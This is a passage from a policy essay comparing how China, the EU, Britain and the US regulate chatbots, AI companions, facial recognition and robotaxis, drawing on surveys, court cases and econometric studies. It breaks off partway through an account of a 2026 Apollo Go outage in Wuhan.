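The filing requirement is formally a registration, and the rules on recommendation algorithms even let companies file up to ten working days after launch. But regulators withheld their acceptance of chatbots until they considered them safe enough, which made the process close to licensing. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by a German institute that studies China, describes the filing website that opened in August 2022 as the start of a licensing system.

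At first, companies had to learn in meetings what "safe enough" meant. The standards body TC260 published a draft list of tests in October 2023 and a final version in February 2024. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. When its staff put 1,000 of them, drawn at random, to the model, at least 900 of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

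### The wait for ERNIE Bot

Baidu introduced its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on 16 March 2023 but limited access to invited users. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, sixteen days after the new rules took effect. Several competitors opened theirs at the same time, which is strong evidence that the companies had all been waiting for permission.

The rules probably don't account for the whole delay of five and a half months. Baidu had used recorded demonstrations in March, and the product may not have been ready for a large audience. Google's Bard is a rough comparison. It opened to a waiting list that same month and dropped the list in most countries about seven weeks later. If Baidu had needed as long, it could have opened ERNIE Bot in early May, and the wait for approval would have delayed the release by almost four months. People in the EU waited about as long for Bard, also because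 of a regulator.

Public fear contributed little to either delay. Many Chinese people evidently wanted ERNIE Bot sooner, since by Baidu's count it answered more than 33 million questions on its first day. The CAC objected to what the chatbot might tell users.

Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that other companies also waited for months, and that some gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. He adds that officials who barely understood algorithms in 2022 learned a great deal from years of meetings with companies, which made enforcement quicker and more reasonable. Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones in the same period. He doesn't credit the regulations for that, but they evidently didn't prevent it.

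The number of approvals is weaker evidence that the process became faster. The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, but the first approvals came only at the end of August 2023, so the monthly rate rose from about 16 to about 20. The total passed 600 in late 2025. The CAC doesn't publish how many companies it turned away or how many never applied, so outsiders can't calculate the share of chatbots that the system stopped.

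### Control, public worry and industrial policy

Officials might have written these rules to protect the Party from the public, to respond to the public's worries, or to help the industry grow. If they wanted control, we would expect the rules to be strictest on politics and on services with large audiences. If they were responding to public worries, we would expect the rules to come after complaints and address them. If they wanted the industry to grow, we would expect them to relax a rule when companies say it is holding them back.

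Political control best explains why the 2023 rules exist. They apply to services that can influence or mobilise people, and they kept their political demands when other demands were dropped. Political control also helps explain the later easing of regulation. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Tiananmen does less damage to the Party than a post that millions share. Regulators may have decided that they had overestimated the danger.

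Industrial policy explains the concessions. Officials made them within three months, when China was behind and its companies were complaining. But if officials had wanted only growth, they would have had little reason to make companies wait months to launch a product in high demand.

There is less evidence that public worry drives the rules. NBR's *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* lists the "lawful rights and interests of citizens" among the stated aims, and TC260's list of risks includes nine kinds of discrimination and eight political dangers. But a rule against discrimination can benefit Chinese citizens whether or not they asked for it, and no outcry like the one over delivery drivers preceded the April 2023 draft.

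Public discontent may have helped to loosen the rules. By mid-2023 more than a fifth of young people in Chinese cities were out of work, and protests against zero-Covid had taken place only months earlier. The Carnegie Endowment counts both among the pressures that made economic recovery urgent and led officials to accept less control over AI. Responsiveness to the public therefore doesn't always slow AI, since a government that fears unrest can promote AI for growth as well as restrict it to protect jobs.

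These explanations overlap, because a Party that fears the public has reasons to please it as well as to censor it. But the filing requirement depends on what people might do after using a chatbot, not on whether they trust it. The 2023 rules are therefore good evidence that officials fear the public, but they do little to counter the premise that distrust of AI changes nothing in China. The rules on delivery algorithms and deepfakes are much better evidence against that premise.

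### Labels on synthetic content

Since 1 September 2025, companies in China have had to label AI-generated content. Some labels are visible, such as the words "AI-generated" on a picture, and others are hidden in the file's metadata.

Regulators had been working towards a labelling rule for years. After the 2019 rules on deepfakes, the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms also required labels, but hardly anyone enforced that requirement, as Sheehan recounts. Several regulations and standards then made it more precise. The final rule took effect on the same day as a technical standard that specified how companies should write the labels.

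People who worry about fraud and fake videos can use a visible label to protect themselves. A hidden label is more useful to platforms and investigators tracing where a file came from. Labelling slows a deployment very little, since a company can add the labels and launch anyway.

### Companion chatbots

The rules on companion chatbots stopped a popular product, at least on the largest apps. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and issued the final text with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July.

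The anger of bereaved parents in the United States may have unintentionally had some influence on China's rules on AI companions. Chinese policy specialists kept citing the lawsuit over the death of the Florida teenager who had used Character.AI. China had no equally publicised death when the CAC wrote its draft, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026) in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. An influential standards body listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September 2025, and the draft followed three months later. China also had its own concerns, and *Why China's government worries about AI* mentions long campaigns against young people's addiction to video games and an apparent rise in "AI boyfriends" as the background to the rules.

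One article of the draft would have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that person's conversations. An existing standard allowed this training unless the user opted out. In *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, a data compliance manager predicted that AI companies would object together and that the final version would differ considerably from the draft, as it had in 2023.

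The final rules are narrower than the draft in at least one respect. The draft covered AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people, which could have included almost any chatbot. The final text, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers only continuous emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and question-and-answer tools are exempt unless they keep up an emotional relationship, so the rules don't cover most of the industry's valuable products. The NDRC was again the second signatory.

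For the services that remain, the rules are demanding. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* describes the main ones:

- Companies may not design a service to make users of any age emotionally dependent on it.
- They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.
- They must remind everyone to take a break after two hours of continuous use.
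- They must assess a service's safety before launch, and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active ones a month.
- App stores must check that a company has filed its assessment before they list the app.

Tencent removed custom characters from Yuanbao on 30 June. Doubao and Qwen, the two largest consumer AI apps in China, with roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, announced in early July that they would do the same around the deadline. Some users who had trained characters to talk like a dead relative mourned the characters online. Others, given ten days' notice, were furious at losing a companion they thought of as a lover. Some parents were relieved.

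This restriction reached further than Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, because adults lost their AI companions too. The public was divided over it, and the users who objected did not get their way. It was less complete than it looked, because ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to Maoxiang, another of its apps built around companion characters, and smaller services kept running. Children can still get past the age checks by registering with an adult's identity or phone number.

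Public worry is a more plausible explanation for the companion rules than for the 2023 rules, because the companion rules address harm to users, and parents had reason to want them. But it was mostly experts and officials who raised the alarm, helped by an American case. The record contains nothing comparable to the drafters' admission that *Renwu*'s readers had influenced them.

### Warnings about OpenClaw

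Although people queued to install OpenClaw, unhappy users may have influenced the official response to it in March 2026. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) reports that a backlash from so-called "lobster victims", named after the program's mascot, prompted regulators to act.

The program's dangers were obvious even without their complaints. It needs broad access to a computer to be useful, and users extend it with add-ons called skills. The American security firm Snyk found critical security problems, such as malicious software, in 13% of the skills on two popular sites. The Wire China reported that China's national cybersecurity emergency team, which answers to the CAC, warned of four hazards. The government also told state-run firms not to install the program on office computers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenClaw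 Frenzy Turns China Into Agentic AI's Biggest Test Bed*.

The victims' complaints may have sped up the warnings, but they don't explain where officials restricted OpenClaw. Officials barred it from banks and other sensitive workplaces, where a leak would hurt the state or the financial system. The pensioners and students who had queued for it could generally keep using it at home. If officials had mainly wanted to calm angry users, they would probably have given those users stronger protection.

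Officials also tried to manage public anxiety about AI directly. The state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* argued that AI had to be controllable and that "technological anxiety must also be controllable", in Sheehan's translation. It asked companies not to exaggerate what their products could do, and told platforms to stop promoting posts that warned people they would be left behind without AI. A government can respond to worry about AI by restricting AI or by restricting speech that worries people, and restricting speech is much easier in China than in a democracy.

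More rules are likely. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'". China had put off a comprehensive AI law while it tried to catch up. The faster pace fits the pattern Carnegie Endowment found in earlier years, in which leaders tighten control once they feel technologically strong. It could also reflect public anxiety about jobs, or officials' own fear of more capable models, and the announcement doesn't make clear which.

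### Which systems the filing process slows

China's filing requirement mainly slows public-facing systems, whether or not they are dangerous. A poetry chatbot has to pass the same test on political questions as one that gives medical advice.

The tests cover some physical dangers, since TC260's list includes inaccurate answers from models used for medical information, psychological counselling or automatic control. But the 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample, so if medical questions made up 5% of it, a model could get them all wrong and still reach the mark. The same is true of political questions, but for those the CAC doesn't rely on the company's own score. Its specialised teams have audited chatbots with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.

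Companies must do even less about the most extreme risks. The 2024 standard advises them to watch for models that could help someone make biological weapons, but sets no test for this. By contrast, California's law on frontier models requires large developers to plan for AI that escapes human control or causes many deaths, as The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) explains. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the newspaper that China's rules focus more on controlling information and protecting data.

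A delay for political reasons can still make people safer by accident. While Baidu waited for approval, for example, ERNIE Bot could not give millions of people bad medical advice. Regulators who have learned to test for subversion could use the same procedure to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and they are extending it to psychological harm in the companion rules.

The filing process can also push companies towards AI uses that don't require filing. The companies that switched from chatbots to industrial applications avoided the political tests, even though a faulty control system in a chemical plant could kill people, unlike a chatbot's remark about Taiwan. Other safety laws may cover the plant, but the generative AI rules don't. As O'Shaughnessy noted, the 2023 draft also didn't address the government's own use of AI. The police could use AI on citizens without filing anything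 under these rules, although companies had to answer for what their chatbots told citizens.

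## Facial recognition in China, Europe and the United States

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with those for other faces. A phone uses it to check one face against a stored picture of its owner, while police can use it to check every passing face in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Scanning a crowd is riskier because people can't refuse it and may not know it's happening.

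Facial recognition can also produce many mistakes even if the software is good. Suppose police scan 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on a watchlist. If the software recognises 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, officers get 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

### What people accept

In *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States in August and September 2019. They left out the 8% who had never heard of facial recognition, so the table gives percentages of the rest.

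| Answer | China | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Oppose it in general | 9% | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Accept its use by government | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| Accept the central government as provider | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Accept private companies as provider | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

Chinese respondents were the most accepting of facial recognition overall, but they were less willing than Americans to have private companies provide it. Fear or politeness may have made Chinese respondents' answers about the government more favorable, but neither obviously explains their lower support for private providers.

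The researchers recruited people through more than 100 phone apps and mobile websites, which offered small rewards such as vouchers. Respondents didn't know the topic before they agreed, so the survey probably did not attract people with strong views on it. Quotas for age, sex and region made each sample resemble the country's internet users aged 18 to 65. People who were offline, many of them rural or old, could not take part.

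Beliefs about the technology predicted acceptance better than age or education. In all four countries, people who thought it more reliable than other ways of checking identity had roughly twice the odds of accepting it, which would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to 67%. People who expected it to violate privacy were less accepting everywhere. Believing that it improves security tripled the odds of acceptance in Germany and at least doubled them in Britain and the United States. For China, the paper gives an odds ratio of 1.0, which would mean no difference, but describes the effect as significant.

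The survey predates the main Chinese lawsuit over facial recognition and the 2020 American protests against police violence. In November 2021, after those protests, Pew Research Center still found that more Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society (46%) than bad (27%).

### A professor and a wildlife park

In October 2019, Hangzhou Safari Park told its annual passholders that they would have to scan their faces to get in. Guo Bing, a law professor who had bought a pass to take his child there at weekends, sued. He told Sixth Tone, in *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*, that when he visited, staff were using their own phones to scan visitors' faces.

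The final ruling, in April 2021, awarded Guo only 1,038 yuan ($158) for breach of contract, according to China Daily's *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case* (2021), and the park had to delete his facial data and fingerprints. The judges held that he had never consented to the scans, although both he and the park said he had, so they did not have to decide whether the park had a legitimate need for the scans. Guo thought they were avoiding a decision that would affect many other businesses. The South China Morning Post reported that the judges also did not examine whether the park could keep turning away people who refused to be scanned.

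Although the compensation was small, the case attracted a lot of attention because many people had similar complaints. Housing estates and shops had installed scanners without asking anyone. Police in Guangxi had arrested an estate agent suspected of scanning homeowners' faces to access their accounts on a government property app and stealing more than 10 million yuan. Online sellers offered a person's details with a video of their face for about 100 yuan. Lao Dongyan, a law professor in Beijing, protested against a scanner at the entrance to her housing estate.

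In March 2021 the state broadcaster's annual consumer rights programme exposed shops that collected customers' faces without consent, and a series of lawsuits followed. That month prosecutors in the southern city of Jiangmen sued local housing estates on behalf of the public. In 2019 Guo had asked a friend in a prosecutor's office to bring such a case, but the friend said the law did not provide enough basis for one.

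The Supreme People's Court issued guidance for judges that July. Its vice-president, Yang Wanming, acknowledged that the public was "increasingly worried", according to IAPP (2021), an association of privacy professionals. China Daily reported that the court cited the shops exposed on television as an example. Public worry therefore very probably influenced the guidance. But a state broadcaster had helped to stir up that worry, during a government crackdown on technology companies. Ordinary people might have had less success against a target that officials wanted to protect.

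### What China forbids to businesses and leaves to the police

Under the Supreme People's Court's *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of Law* (2021), a hotel, shopping mall or bank that scans faces unlawfully violates its customers' rights, and they can bring a civil suit. If a housing estate makes a face scan the only way to get in, a resident who objects can demand another way. Estate managers also need consent from owners and tenants before collecting their facial data (Caixin Global, 2021). But anyone who processes facial data to safeguard public security is exempt from liability, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Imposes Stricter Limits on Facial Recognition Technology* (2021).

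The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) makes a similar distinction. It classes facial data as sensitive, so a company that relies on consent must get separate consent to process it. Cameras that identify people in public places must be necessary for public security, and their operators can't use the pictures for anything else without consent. State bodies may process data to perform their legal duties and don't have to tell people if doing so would interfere with those duties.

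More detailed rules took effect on 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) does not mention shops or housing estates by name, but several articles apply to them:

- If another method would work as well, a face scan can't be the only way to prove identity.
- Nobody may trick or pressure people into a scan by saying that it will improve the service.
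- Scanners in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs.
- Facial data must stay on the device unless the person separately consents or another law allows its transfer.
- An organisation that stores 100,000 people's facial data must register with the regulator.

A mall therefore can't lawfully scan customers' faces to study their shopping habits without their knowledge, and a housing estate has to offer residents an alternative, such as a key card. These rules limit how scanners are used, but most of the scanners can stay.

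*New Rules on Facial Recognition Released* (Wang, 2025) quotes a CAC official as saying the technology had "drawn significant public attention". Businesses also got some of what they wanted. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) explains that the CAC changed its 2023 draft partly to avoid excessive restraints. The draft had required registration at 10,000 people, for example. The final measures also exempt research and the training of algorithms, so they hardly restrict the companies that develop the software.

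The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the measures jointly with the CAC and helps enforce them. A separate decree, the *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), makes local governments responsible for cameras on main roads, bridges and squares. It bans cameras in hotel rooms, dormitories and toilets, and lets state bodies view footage only as far as their legal duties require. But it doesn't require a judge's approval, and police officers who abuse the system face discipline from their own superiors or another government department. Anyone who moves or dismantles a street camera without permission risks a fine of up to 5,000 yuan if they refuse to correct the violation or the consequences are serious.

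Guo could sue a wildlife park, but a resident with the same objection to a police camera has no comparable remedy. The police also use facial recognition in the most dangerous ways. Kostka and colleagues mention the tracking of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which these rules have not visibly restrained.

### American bans and their limits

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Civil liberties groups had campaigned for the ban, and the city's supervisors passed it eight to one. The police had already stopped testing the technology in 2017, so the ban mainly prevented future use.

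More than a dozen cities followed, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. Portland, Oregon, also banned shops, hotels and restaurants from using facial recognition. California barred it from police body cameras for three years, then let the law lapse.

Suppliers of facial recognition also became more cautious after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, which set off protests. Within three weeks of the murder, IBM abandoned general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon paused sales of its software to police for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until Congress passed a law regulating the technology. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. The protests almost certainly caused these decisions, since the companies had resisted similar demands for years. But police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had copied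 billions of pictures from websites.

Several governments soon loosened their restrictions. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020, then allowed it again in violent crime investigations in July 2022, after a steep rise in murders. That same month, Virginia replaced a near-ban with conditions on police use. In March 2024, San Francisco voters decided to let police try new surveillance tools for a year before the city's supervisors approve a policy.

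Police also found ways around the rules. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A year later it revealed that New Orleans police had broken the city's rules by receiving live alerts from a private camera network.

A city ban on facial recognition does little to limit federal use of it. In February 2021, the Minneapolis council banned city departments, including the police, from using the technology. Early in 2026, the federal government sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that the agents carried Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches several government databases. The paper cites the city's estimate that the operation led to 4,000 arrests. It doesn't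 report how many depended on the app, but it describes the app as integral to the campaign.

*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status by scanning their face. Congress has never passed a general law on police use of facial recognition, so opponents have to rely on lawsuits and on state and local rules. President Trump had also promised mass deportations before he won the 2024 election, and many voters wanted the deportations the app is meant to support, whether or not they would have approved of the app itself.

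American businesses face few limits on facial recognition in most states. The main exception is Illinois, where a 2008 law requires consent to collect facial data and lets people sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such suit. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

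### Europe's ban with exceptions

The EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with three exceptions. They may use it to:

1. look for missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking;
2. prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack;
3. find suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder.

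A country must first pass a law allowing such use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act has looser rules for searching recorded video, so police can still identify someone the day after a demonstration.

The European Parliament voted for a full ban in June 2023, but national governments insisted on exceptions. Organised groups did most of the campaigning. Their official petition collected about 80,000 signatures, far short of the million it needed. Distrust among the wider public may have helped them in Germany, where acceptance of facial recognition was lowest in the 2019 survey. Privacy advocates there had criticised a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, and in January 2020 the interior minister dropped a plan to install facial recognition at 135 stations.

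EU data protection law also restricts businesses, which usually need customers' explicit consent to use facial recognition on them. Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million in 2021 for scanning the faces of everyone who entered some of its shops, to find people with court orders against them.

### Britain's expansion

British police have used live facial recognition more freely than any other police in Western Europe. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, after a resident, Ed Bridges, sued with the help of the campaign group Liberty. The judges found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its rules and resumed using the technology. In January 2026 the government announced that it would increase the number of facial recognition vans from ten to 50.

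By November 2026, UK police were using live facial recognition in Westminster and Croydon in a campaign against knife crime, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026). That same week, the Home Office promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reported that civil liberties groups had called the cameras "intrusive" and "indiscriminate". The planned Police Reform Bill would cover law enforcement in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

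Opponents in Britain have won conditions on facial recognition, though some are still only promises, and the number of cameras is growing. British police can use the technology on an ordinary shopping street for purposes that would not meet the EU's tests.

### Police purchases after unrest in China

Public discontent can also speed up a risky deployment. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Chinese police buy more facial recognition AI after local unrest. The researchers collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a global news database. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial recognition companies, and found 28,023 purchases by police and other security bodies. In one of these purchases, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover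 at least 30 million people.

They then compared each prefecture, an area usually made up of a city and its surroundings, with itself over time. In simplified form, their equation is:

Purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between prefectures, such as in wealth or levels of unrest, and the quarter effect removes changes that happened across China at once, such as falling camera prices. The controls account for local income, population and government revenue. The coefficient β measures the remaining link between unrest and later purchases.

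The estimate of β was about 0.20, so a rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies) led to a rise in purchases of about 0.20 standard deviations. That means about 18 more events in a quarter led to about 0.7 more contracts, when the average prefecture signed 1.7 such contracts a quarter. A very turbulent quarter therefore increased purchases considerably, but a single protest usually made almost no difference, since it took roughly 27 events to produce one extra contract.

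Unrest and purchases might have shared a cause, such as a new factory that brought in money and angry workers. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather, which affects whether people gather but has little obvious connection with police contracts. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 divisions was 0.24, so the true effect is probably closer to the original 0.20.

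The timing also suggests that police were reacting to unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, rose most in the quarter after it, and then fell. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

The purchases seem to have reduced protest. Weather that usually leads to protests had about a quarter less effect where police had accumulated one standard deviation more of the technology. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. Companies also produced about 49% more software in the two years after their first police contract in an area with unrest, some of it for ordinary customers. Repression may therefore have given the Chinese AI industry an advantage over America's that is unrelated to public optimism.

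Several things limit what the study can establish:

- The unrest was mostly about other matters, so the study does not test how police respond to distrust of facial recognition.
- A contract doesn't reveal the buyer's motive. Police may have had ordinary crime in mind.
- News reports miss many protests in a censored country, although the researchers found similar numbers in reports by Radio Free Asia.
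- Storms might lead police to replace cameras or buy emergency equipment. But weather did not predict purchases unless there was also unrest elsewhere in China.
- The main results leave out contracts signed by provinces, which account for almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang.

Even so, unrest probably caused some of the purchases. Chinese officials who fear the public may restrict a technology that could provoke protests and buy one that helps prevent them.

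### Whether fear of crime has a similar effect in democracies

British ministers responded similarly to the riots in several English towns that followed the murder of three girls in Southport. In August 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of facial recognition, although these rioters had not been protesting about cameras either.

Fear of crime probably has a larger effect than riots do. New Orleans loosened its ban when murders were rising, and the British government presents its cameras as a way to catch people carrying knives. In the survey, Britons and Americans who think facial recognition makes them safer are much more likely to accept it, so politicians who want to look tough on crime can gain votes by deploying it.

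These cases are weaker evidence than the Chinese study because they are not a random sample. Some cities kept their bans while crime rose, and police might have bought the software anyway as it improved. A fair comparison would need purchase records from hundreds of American or British police forces, matched with local changes in crime and protest.

Frightened voters in democracies often ask for facial recognition cameras and expect them to be aimed at someone else, whereas the Chinese protesters in the study were the people the police wanted to watch. If the cameras in London identify the wrong person, that person can sue and newspapers can report the mistake. Such pressure has already forced one police force to change its rules.

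### Businesses and the state

The table sets out the position in late 2026.

| Place | Shops and housing estates | Police and other state bodies |
|---|---|---|
| China | Must usually offer an alternative to a face scan | Broad powers, with supervision inside the government |
| European Union | Usually need explicit consent | Live use only for serious cases, normally with prior approval |
| Britain | General data protection law, with a code planned | Growing live use, with a new law and watchdog planned |
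| United States | Few limits outside some states and cities | Local bans and limits that don't bind federal agents |

China has mainly restricted businesses' use of facial recognition, while American cities have mainly restricted its use by their own police. San Francisco's ban left shops free to scan customers. These restrictions roughly match whom people distrusted in 2019. In China, 60% accepted the central government as a provider of the technology and 17% accepted companies, while Americans were almost as wary of the government as of companies. Germans had little trust in either, and EU law restricts both. Britain fits the pattern less well, because its people were much warier of companies than of the government, but its rules for companies are fairly loose.

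Public opinion can't be the whole explanation in China, where the Party would very probably keep its cameras even if most people objected. Chinese distrust of companies did affect commercial facial recognition, but the public seems to have been unable to slow police use, which is more dangerous. A shop that misuses a face scan can expose customers to fraud, while the police can use one to detain people for their politics or religion.

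## Robotaxis in China and the United States

Robotaxi companies need permits from city governments in China and from the state government in California. Officials in both places have used their power over permits several times since 2023 to stop the cars or limit their spread. They may have been responding to an accident or breakdown, to the anger of drivers who feared for their income, or to a general distrust of driverless cars.

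### Wuhan's taxi drivers in 2024

Baidu launched its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan in August 2022, according to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. In March 2024 it began running cars around the clock in some districts with no staff on board, according to NBC New York. The cars drove timidly. One passenger told the Hangzhou newspaper 钱江晚报 (2024) that his car waited at turns for distant oncoming traffic while drivers behind him honked. Wuhan residents called the cars "silly radishes", a pun on the service's Chinese name, according to Bloomberg's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024).

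The rides were also very cheap. A trip of almost ten kilometres cost about 14 yuan ($1.93), roughly a third of Baidu's list price, after a discount of almost 26 yuan. Taxi drivers were therefore competing with subsidised fares as well as driverless cars.

In late June a local taxi company, Wuhan Jianshe, complained in a public letter that four of its 159 taxis had quit since April because of falling income, and asked for more restrictions on where robotaxis could run. More of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, which had been hurting taxi drivers for years, than about robotaxis, but Sheehan writes that the parts about robotaxis caused the stir online. Those parts accused technology companies of snatching drivers' "rice bowls", or livelihoods. Drivers also petitioned the city's transport authority to limit the service.

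An Apollo Go car then hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light. Newhanfu's *The Rise of Robotaxi with "Apollo Go"* dates the accident to 7 July. The pedestrian was not seriously hurt, and people online disagreed about the accident. But talk of robotaxis taking people's jobs kept growing, and by 10 July Apollo Go was one of the ten most popular topics on Weibo.

The city first tried to reassure people. That day its traffic police said the taxi trade remained stable and that Baidu had just over 400 robotaxis in Wuhan, not the rumored 1,000, according to TMTPost's *Wuhan Transport Bureau Says Driving Industry Remains Stable* (2024). Wuhan had around 17,000 ordinary taxis, according to CNN figures quoted by HumanProgress, so robotaxis made up less than 3% of the city's cabs. Drivers mostly feared what would come next, because Baidu planned to have 1,000 robotaxis there by the end of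 the year. "Everyone will go hungry," a part-time driver predicted in Reuters' *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace*.

According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report, Chinese regulators froze approvals for several months in late 2024 to calm public sentiment, and permits resumed in early 2025. No Chinese authority seems to have announced the freeze. Scanlon similarly reports that the authorities stopped approving Baidu's new vehicles and its expansion into more cities, though the two accounts may share a source. Neither makes clear whether the freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors.

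Someone told Sheehan a more dramatic version, in which taxi drivers organised a "strike" by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, which paralysed the system. He searched online and found no trace of it. Censors may have deleted the evidence, or the story may be a rumour. Several people in Chinese AI policy told him separately that the events in Wuhan had made officials take job losses seriously, but a petition and an outcry on Weibo could have done that without a strike.

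The letter, the collision and the police statement are well documented. The press has reported the freeze, but officials have not confirmed it. The evidence for the strike is hearsay.

If the reports are right, drivers' anger very probably caused the freeze. Regulators also had technical reasons for caution. Several cars stalled in Wuhan that July and blocked traffic, and a mapping fault interrupted the service in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* ("Users find they can hail Apollo Go in parts of Wuhan", 2026). But these faults were small, and public sentiment is the only reason Bloomberg mentions.

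The freeze slowed Baidu's growth but didn't reverse it. By March 2026, Wuhan had more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars, according to Caixin Global. Baidu therefore reached its planned fleet at most 15 months late, and its losses on cheap rides may explain part of the delay.

### The Xiaomi crash and driver-assistance claims

A driver-assistance system steers and brakes, but the person at the wheel must watch the road and remains responsible. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, was using such a system at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province when it came to roadworks. The system sounded a warning and the driver took over, but within a few seconds the car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, killing three university students.

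Carmakers had marketed these systems as "smart driving", which many buyers took to mean that the car could drive itself. On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the industry ministry met nearly 60 representatives of the car industry. It told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" for driver assistance, and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. That September, Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 cars to correct the software.

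The crash caused an uproar online, which probably made the ministry act faster and more publicly. But the ministry had already begun to tighten the rules. In February, a month before the crash, it and the market regulator issued a notice on exaggerated claims and software updates, and the April meeting was about carrying out that notice. Mandatory technical rules took longer. The ministry opened comments on a draft standard for driver assistance on 16 April 2026, exactly a year after the meeting, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026).

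California took much longer to act on a similar complaint than China, where carmakers got their instructions in one meeting. In July 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla had the chance to defend itself before an administrative judge, and the department did not rule against the company until December 2025, almost three and a half years later. Tesla then dropped the word "Autopilot" from its advertising in the state.

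### A hundred stopped cars

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began stopping in the middle of the road in Wuhan. At least 100 broke down, a traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026). Some stopped in fast traffic on elevated roads, and other drivers rear-ended several, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Police said nobody was injured.

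Some passengers waited almost two hours for help. According to 凤凰网, one said the system cut off his emergency calls and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times. Another got an answer within seconds, learned that the network had failed and walked away.

The police said they suspected a system failure. A later article on 凤凰网 says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and followed a rule that makes them stop where they are if they can't drive safely. This explanation is plausible but unofficial. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation, but in early September Baidu had still not explained the fault.

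Officials and the company acted in stages:

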